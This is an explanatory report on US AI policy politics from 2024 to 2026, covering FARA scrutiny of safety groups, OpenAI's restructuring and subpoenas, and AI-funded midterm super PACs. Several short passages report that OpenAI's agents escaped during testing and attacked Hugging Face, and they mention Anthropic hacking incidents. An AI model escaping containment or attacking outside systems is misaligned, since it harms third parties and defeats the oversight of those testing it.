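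In 2024, a year before legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, Grunewald's institute had also published a proposal for verifying chips' locations. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip is not in mainland China. A slower reply would prove little, since the network might be busy.

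The proposal may have influenced the bill, and it at least gave legislators an answer to the claim that tracking was impossible. But one of the bill's House sponsors, Bill Foster, is a physicist who could have worked out the method himself. Safety donors have also funded national-security think tanks, including the one that published the smuggling study, so it is often unclear which movement deserves credit.

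Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups backed tighter chip export controls, and political groups that had received money from Anthropic promoted candidates who favoured them. The bills did not pass in the first months after that support, but they gained momentum in November 2026, when Huang's contacts with a former Megaspeed executive became a national-security scandal. Some US officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, although Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. The groups had helped prepare measures before the scandal, but they did not create the pressure on Congress to use them.

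### Cruz's request about the Centre for the Governance of AI

Safety groups have faced accusations of foreign influence themselves. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and report their activities, and wilful violators can go to prison. A foreign principal can be a government, political party, company, other organisation or person.

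Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that an agent acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. Someone does not become an agent just by being foreign or agreeing with a foreign government. FARA also exempts several activities, including ordinary commerce and purely academic work. A sovereign wealth fund can therefore generally buy shares in an AI developer without anyone registering as its agent.

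On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department for records about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit that began at Oxford University. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that the Centre should register as a foreign agent. The Centre had commented on proposed American policies, spoken at a Senate AI Insight Forum and met policymakers in Washington, and it was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

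Cruz described the Centre's American branch as a shell with a "virtual office" and pointed out that most of its directors were foreign. He also noted that draft federal guidance on misuse of AI models cited the Centre several times, and concluded that the Centre seemed to have helped shape the guidance.

These facts show that the Centre was foreign and politically active, but not that the British government directed its work, since two organisations can collaborate without either controlling the other. Cruz had a better technical argument about the American branch, because a foreign non-profit can itself be a foreign principal. But agents of private foreign organisations can often register as ordinary lobbyists instead, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary of their work. Cruz's letter dealt only with the academic exemption, which he correctly said does not cover policy advocacy.

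He also listed some activities that American officials had asked for. Agencies invite anyone to comment, and senators chose the forum's speakers. If taking part carried a serious risk of prosecution, officials would hear less from foreign researchers, while large developers could still send their American staff.

A spokesperson for the Centre called it "strictly independent" and promised to cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately respond to FedScoop. The department keeps FARA investigations confidential and cannot give updates on tips, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the public may not learn what came of the request.

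### Later claims about foreign funding

In February 2025, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, limited criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to conduct resembling traditional espionage. But that September, Trump ordered agencies to investigate possible FARA violations by some non-profits and their funders as part of a campaign against political violence, according to Mondaq's *Government Scrutiny Of Nonprofits Intensifies*. In September 2026, the Justice Department reminded the public of the penalties for failing to register, which Mondaq's *DOJ Reminds Public Of Penalties For Unregistered Foreign Agents* says may signal more enforcement.

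By then, accusations of foreign influence over AI had shifted from Britain to China. In May 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published a report arguing that a foreign campaign was behind much of the opposition to American data centres. It claimed that charities with foreign ties, including those of a Swiss and a British billionaire, gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy organisations. The report's author, Sam Lyman, had been an adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*.

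That total covers far more than AI, and none of the named donors are Chinese. In June, Senator Tom Cotton repeated the figure in a letter alleging that the Chinese Communist Party led a network of foreign actors trying to manipulate American opinion on data centres. He asked the Justice Department to investigate. In the letter, he acknowledged that nobody in the network had faced charges under FARA (Office of Sen. Cotton, 2026).

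Cotton came closest to criticising the safety movement when he faulted Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. Two of the four speakers were academics based in China, whom Cotton called "Chinese government affiliates". Safety researchers talk to Chinese scientists because an international agreement would need China. Those conversations can also be useful to Beijing, but a public panel is weak evidence of secret contacts.

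In July, six House Republicans asked whether any organisation campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute and an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations, but names no AI safety group. One of the six, Nathaniel Moran, later became a co-chair of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, so concern about foreign money extends beyond opponents of AI safety.

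The letter also complains that Chinese and Russian state media oppose American export controls. Most safety groups that work on chips want stricter controls, the opposite of what those outlets promote.

In September, two House committee chairs urged the tax authorities to examine China-linked funding of opposition to data centres, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). A tax investigation could harm a non-profit more than having to register under FARA, because a charity that lost its tax-exempt status might also lose its donors.

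## OpenAI's restructuring: state attorneys general and subpoenas to non-profits

Charity law can cause trouble for advocacy groups, but it has also given them a way to challenge OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. When OpenAI tried to free its business from the non-profit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, even though neither state then had a law on frontier AI.

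### Why two state officials had a say

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, so its directors cannot give them to investors. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, as the California Department of Justice (2025) noted in its later agreement with OpenAI.

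Ordinary citizens usually lack standing to sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. The campaigners therefore had to persuade the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California.

The two attorneys general also had leverage because OpenAI needed to restructure quickly. Since 2019 it had run its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring for months, which would have been expensive even if OpenAI had eventually won.

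In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

### Briefs and open letters

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI before starting xAI, was already suing to stop the change. Encode filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting some of his arguments, and a group of former OpenAI employees later filed another. Such a brief lets outsiders argue a point without being parties to the case, so they don't need standing. Jennings used one to tell the court she was reviewing the plan, according to *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*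 from Mealey's.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring before trial. Musk first had to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, a question she considered "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The attorneys general had a simpler case because their authority to supervise the charity did not depend on Musk's donations.

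The next month, more than 30 people asked the attorneys general to intervene. According to Fortune, they included nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), argued that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, not to build it, and opposed moving control of the technology from a charity to a profit-making company. According to Lawfare, they also wanted the officials to make OpenAI explain how the change would serve its original purpose.

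A separate coalition of California foundations, unions and civic organisations, now called EyesOnOpenAI, also lobbied Bonta but focused more on the billions of dollars in charitable assets. The two campaigns could therefore give him different reasons to act, and neither had to convince him that AI might cause a catastrophe.

### The revised plan and the October conditions

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It still planned to create the public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' profits. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that this might be a step in the right direction but that OpenAI had given few details. "Control" could mean running the business, as the non-profit already did, or only choosing the directors of a company that then served its shareholders.

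Bonta and Jennings agreed in late October not to object to the restructuring, in return for a list of commitments. The table is based on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The second column is close to what the campaigners had wanted to keep.

| Issue | Before | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | At best, directors would balance the two | Directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but can balance the two elsewhere |
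| The non-profit's control | It managed the business | A minority shareholder's rights | It appoints the company's directors and can remove them; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the non-profit | No special role | No special role |
| The non-profit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares; no profits above the caps |

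The Safety and Security Committee is the most important of these concessions for AI safety groups. It belongs to the non-profit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can observe all of the company's board meetings. The committee can require precautions or stop a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that effectively gives the committee a right of approval over safety matters.

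The committee already had the power to stop a release, so the agreement mainly prevents OpenAI from quietly removing that power. This is still valuable because the December plan would have left the non-profit with no say over safety. But the fullest description of the committee's powers is apparently in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee is using those powers.

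The campaigners did not secure non-profit governance of AGI or preserve the non-profit's claim to profits above the caps. They also regretted that directors could still put profit first in decisions such as what to lobby for. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The non-profit can claim its extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the company would have to reach a value of roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain feared that this would give the non-profit a reason to favour speed when its safety committee ought to be cautious.

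Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did try once, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. That episode supports Weissman's view more than it refutes it, because Altman was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

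### How much the campaign contributed

The campaign did not start the reviews. Jennings began hers on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans and months before the open letter. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

Jennings's office attributes OpenAI's change of plan in May to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and does not mention the campaigners. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said at the time that the company had also listened to civic leaders. Both accounts are a little self-serving, since elected officials like to take credit and a company under investigation wants to look responsive.

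Some of the pressure on OpenAI was unrelated to the campaign. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to its board about suicides linked to chatbots and reminded it that they were still reviewing the restructuring, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. OpenAI may also have had its own reason to keep the non-profit in charge. Musk had tried to buy control of OpenAI in February, and the Financial Times reported that month that the company was considering giving the non-profit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this possible motive in a footnote.

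The campaign probably had more effect on the details. A standard public benefit corporation would have treated the mission as one interest among several, and the campaigners had explained this problem by mid-May. The October conditions fixed it only for safety and security. The attorneys general might have arrived at the same conditions without the campaign, because Jennings had hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. But the former OpenAI employees in the campaign knew the company's earlier promises well, and they made it politically harder to approve the restructuring quietly.

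### The subpoenas

While the reviews were under way, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena documents from some of its critics. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for evidence, which a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside the case. OpenAI asked Encode about any role Musk had played in founding the group and any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg, according to a San Francisco Standard article quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's lawyer, answered that no such documents existed.

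The Midas Project, a small AI industry watchdog, received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped organise the California coalition.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He argued that Encode had involved itself in the case by siding with Musk, and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring at the time.

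It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask Encode whether Musk had funded its brief, but it is much harder to see why a dispute about Musk's donations required a watchdog's messages to journalists and lawmakers. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found even the funding question difficult to connect to the case, and he warned that the requests would discourage criticism. He explained in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that searching an organisation's records and asking a court to cancel the subpoena are both expensive.

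Johnston said insurers had also refused to cover The Midas Project because they had read about the subpoena. Small non-profits are unusually vulnerable to this kind of cost. Meta called the subpoena it received about Musk's takeover bid "overly burdensome" (Fortune (2025)), but it could easily afford lawyers to object.

Calvin said he had refused to hand over his private messages. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether the non-profits had to comply. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's charitable-trust claim to go to trial (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI had won by late May (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026)). The subpoenas have probably lost their purpose unless an appeal revives the case.

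Developers, like their critics, can take complaints to state attorneys general. Weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

### The first year under the conditions

Under one condition, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the non-profit's directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. It met this minimum by appointing the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The non-profit's other nine directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year.

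The assessment also claims, incorrectly, that the California agreement requires OpenAI to give the safety committee enough staff and resources. The agreement only requires the company to provide what the non-profit reasonably needs for its mission. The committee could use this requirement to get more staff, but nobody can force the committee to ask for them.

Critics have also pointed out that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form. This probably matters less than it sounds, because the agreement preserves the mission in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, which the company cannot change by rewording a tax form.

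In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, by then a coalition of more than 50 organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal. It argued that the Musk trial was revealing evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its mission for profit (EyesOnOpenAI (2026)). The coalition could only make a request, because California and OpenAI are the only parties to the agreement and both must consent to end it.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee's right to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models and require precautions, but published accounts of the attack do not show what the committee knew about the testing environment.

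Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and, around the end of the month, served OpenAI with a subpoena about that attack and other cybersecurity risks (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The 2025 agreement already entitled his office to quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI staff and timely information about the company's operations. That he still needed a subpoena suggests he had not learned enough from the meetings. Jennings's office also served OpenAI with a subpoena, Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

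On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

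News reports describe claims under public nuisance and unfair competition law, and do not mention any claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement. The attack gave Bonta a concrete event to sue over, and he could have brought these claims without the restructuring, so the campaign deserves little credit for the lawsuit.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)) and has referred to 80 known incidents (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, but a court could find many violations in one incident. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

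The order he wants on secure testing and monitoring could matter more than the money, because a judge could tell OpenAI which precautions to adopt, whereas SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own. But other developers would have to follow the order only if California sued them too or the legislature turned it into law.

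## The 2026 midterm elections and developers' money on both sides

The November 2026 elections chose the Congress that will decide whether to override state AI laws. Two networks of political groups, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on the elections, and both received money from people who run large AI developers. OpenAI's president was one of the main donors while two state attorneys general were investigating the company.

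### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach to elections. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They spent $40 million of it helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. Leading the Future's ads, like Fairshake's, mostly discuss subjects that voters already care about and don't mention the industry paying for them. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had advised Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican digital strategist.

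Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections) |
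| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main aim | A single national framework instead of differing state laws | Stronger safeguards, chip export controls, and no preemption without adequate federal rules |

The two networks disagree less than their ads suggest. Both support some rules, including online protections for children, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Vlasto said his group supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

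Neither network discloses all its funding. Their non-profits can keep donors secret, and Public First Action does, although Anthropic announced its own donations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, with a combined $65 million.

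### Anthropic's gifts and the spending totals

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February and another $20 million on 21 July. Reports of its support therefore give either $20 million or $40 million, depending on their date. The New Republic's September article *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* gives the correct total of $40 million.

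Many early reports, including Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), were wrong about what the money was for. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had barred its first gift from being used to influence federal elections. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to elect a candidate at any level of government.

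Transformer argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First, because politicians who supported regulation could believe that a very rich company would defend them. The restriction may also matter less than it seems. A non-profit of this kind usually has to keep electoral work below half of its spending, so if Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of its other donors' money on elections.

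The non-profit can also run ads that praise politicians without asking anyone to vote for them. In one, it asked New Jersey voters to call Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urge him to support AI safeguards.

Anthropic's staff gave Public First money that it could use in elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC in May. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) reports that Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million in total. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that employees gave $2.15 million in addition to Amodei's gift.

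Estimates of the networks' total spending differ even more. Public First spent over $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. But federal election records show that the two networks together spent only $50.7 million on the primaries and, by 26 October, about $8.5 million on general elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

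These records do not cover races for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, in which Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds. They also omit much of the non-profits' issue advertising, and spending rose in the final week. These omissions could explain the gap, but outsiders cannot check Public First's figure. Even the higher totals are small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections.

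### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had wanted a stricter law than the one Hochul signed.

Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores without asking Democrats to support weaker AI rules. Early ones criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left because of the company's work for that agency, and noted that a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future. According to the Los Angeles Times, later ads linked Bores to the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. Public First's ads did discuss AI, and presented Bores as an engineer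 who had stood up to large technology companies.

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. HR NEWS (2026) gives $8.2 million and $13.2 million. Dream NYC, a separate super PAC funded mainly by an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, spent more than $1.7 million to support him. Some counts may include that money in Public First's total, which would explain most of the difference between the two Public First figures.

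Bores lost to his assembly colleague Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 35% to 39.1% with 85% of the vote counted. The AI networks had spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, but a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Including that money, the groups opposing Bores spent about $18 million and those supporting him about $15 million. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler.

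A switch of about 2% of voters from Lasher to Bores would have tied the race. The $8 million in attack ads could plausibly have moved that many votes, but the ads also made Bores nationally known and attracted much of the money that supported him. He said in February that being an open target of the AI industry had been "nothing but a benefit so far". Without a similar race that the networks ignored, nobody can tell whether the attacks helped or hurt him overall.

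Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the network wanted to frighten lawmakers away from regulating the industry, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Illinois Governor Pritzker still signed the audit law two weeks after the defeat, but any legislators who quietly decided not to propose a bill would be much harder to identify.

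### OpenAI's employees and the second $25 million

Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers attributed the donations to anger at Leading the Future's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Leading the Future had trouble keeping its donors. The Brockmans had promised it $50 million and given half, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages in which OpenAI employees objected to the donations. They warned that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, according to a summary of the leaked messages in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (Emarat Al Youm,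 2026).

Around the end of September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the other $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

OpenAI's employees had leverage that advocacy groups lack, because a developer cannot easily replace its researchers. They probably used it partly because of the Bores race and partly because the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Even after their success, the Leading the Future network still had $34 million in late October.

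### Win rates and safe seats

Both networks claimed success in November. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call, so its final rate could reach 90%.

These rates mostly reflect which candidates the networks chose. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 42 winners out of 48, or 88%, even if its ads change no votes. A group that backs four candidates with a 95% chance and 13 with a 50% chance should expect about ten winners out of 17. These numbers are invented, but they produce almost exactly the networks' actual results.

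Leading the Future favoured likely winners. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, both solidly Republican states, it supported the leading candidates for the Republican Senate nominations, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Public First's committees also supported the Oklahoma candidate, Kevin Hern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. That race is therefore no evidence of which network spent its money better. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

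The defeats of candidates the networks backed are also poor evidence about the networks' effect. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Republicans did badly across the country, and some Republicans backed by Public First lost too.

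White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent $166 million, about two-thirds of the two industries' total, so this result may be better evidence about cryptocurrency money than about AI money.

Money is more likely to matter in close primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina and co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener will bring years of experience with AI bills to Congress, which could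 help safety groups more than another sympathetic vote would.

Guardrails Alliance, another group formed to oppose Leading the Future, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and $300,000 for the challenger who beat him. Leading the Future had endorsed Gomez but spent nothing on him.

### The exit polls

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In other exit polling, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. That question combined two subjects, and many people who oppose a local data centre are worried about electricity bills or water. Voters can also have several major factors, so the result does not show that AI decided 56% of votes.

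The results still give politicians a reason to fear voters more than Leading the Future's ads. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would fear voters more. But Congress cannot infer from voters' general dislike of AI whether to require annual audits or safety reports within 72 hours, so lobbyists will have many opportunities to influence those details.

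### What political money buys

A network that mainly backs likely winners may want access to them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment on whether donors find it easier to get meetings. A political organisation working with the researchers asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, but told only a randomly chosen group of offices about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

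The researchers assigned the offices at random, so their result is good evidence that being known as a donor helps people get meetings. Evidence from an earlier experiment is less clear. In Chin, Bond and Geva (2000), congressional staff filled in a hypothetical schedule and favoured constituents but not political action committees. Neither experiment tested super PACs' advertising. A candidate may be more grateful for $1 million of ads than for an ordinary donation, but the ads may be harder to defend in public.

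Meetings with politicians may not win their votes. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after benefiting from over $2 million of Leading the Future's ads. The network was also one of the main supporters of Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah, who called for federal guardrails after he won. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one of the network's Democratic ads, which said McAdams had fought against Trump's movement, and a Republican ad in Texas that called a candidate a "MAGA warrior". Winners who campaigned on such different messages may not agree about AI in office.

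Leading the Future may need only a few well-placed allies to help block strict rules, while Public First has to help build a majority to pass them. Access is therefore probably worth more to Leading the Future, though the group would lose this advantage if it tried to get Congress to pass preemption, which would also require a majority.

### Do safety rules serve incumbents?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state bills that he said were harming start-ups. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) quotes the accusation in its account of Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action.

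Some scholars make a broader version of this argument. Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), warns that companies could capture AI safety regulation for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* explains why this might happen. A few large companies have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while its costs are spread over many people who each have little reason to fight it. The article recommends relying mostly on general laws, such as fraud and negligence law, and letting courts adapt them. That would avoid special rules for incumbents, but courts could usually act only after a model had harmed someone.

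Fixed compliance costs may also favor incumbents. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. But most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would not burden a typical start-up. Some of the largest incumbents, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, also opposed SB 1047.

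Sacks's accusation is more plausible if the rivals are other large developers. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and tests its models, so a law requiring both would cost it less than a competitor that does neither. It also supports chip export controls and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. These measures would make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic.

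Anthropic denies that its proposals are meant to benefit it and says effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That could be true even if the rules also hurt its competitors. A commercial motive is a reason to examine a proposal closely, but it does not show that the proposal is bad for the public.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, makes nearly the opposite criticism, arguing that companies can use safety techniques and evaluations to avoid regulation or to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The White House accord mostly fits this description, since the independent audits companies promised are voluntary. SB 53 partly fits it, since companies still write their own safety frameworks. Illinois's compulsory audits fit it less well.

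Sacks's criticism supports having fewer AI rules, while Yew and Judge's supports giving companies less control over those rules. A politician who quotes both to discredit safety groups would have to explain which problem is worse.

### How to recognise dependence on Anthropic

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic's second gift would bring the total to at least $100 million, with no more than about 40% coming from Anthropic. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google have also donated. Even so, the group would probably have to make large cuts if it lost Anthropic, its largest known donor.

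Shared opinions are weak evidence of dependence, because donors look for groups they already agree with. Stronger evidence would be a change in Public First's policy soon after a gift, or documents showing that Anthropic had approved its positions or choice of candidates. Another test is whether Public First criticises Anthropic's hacking incidents as strongly as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

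SB 1047 is some evidence that safety groups can disagree with Anthropic, since its sponsors wanted a stricter bill in 2024 than the company did. But Public First did not exist then, so its independence has not been tested in a similar dispute. It could make its independence easier to judge by publishing its donors and the conditions attached to their gifts.
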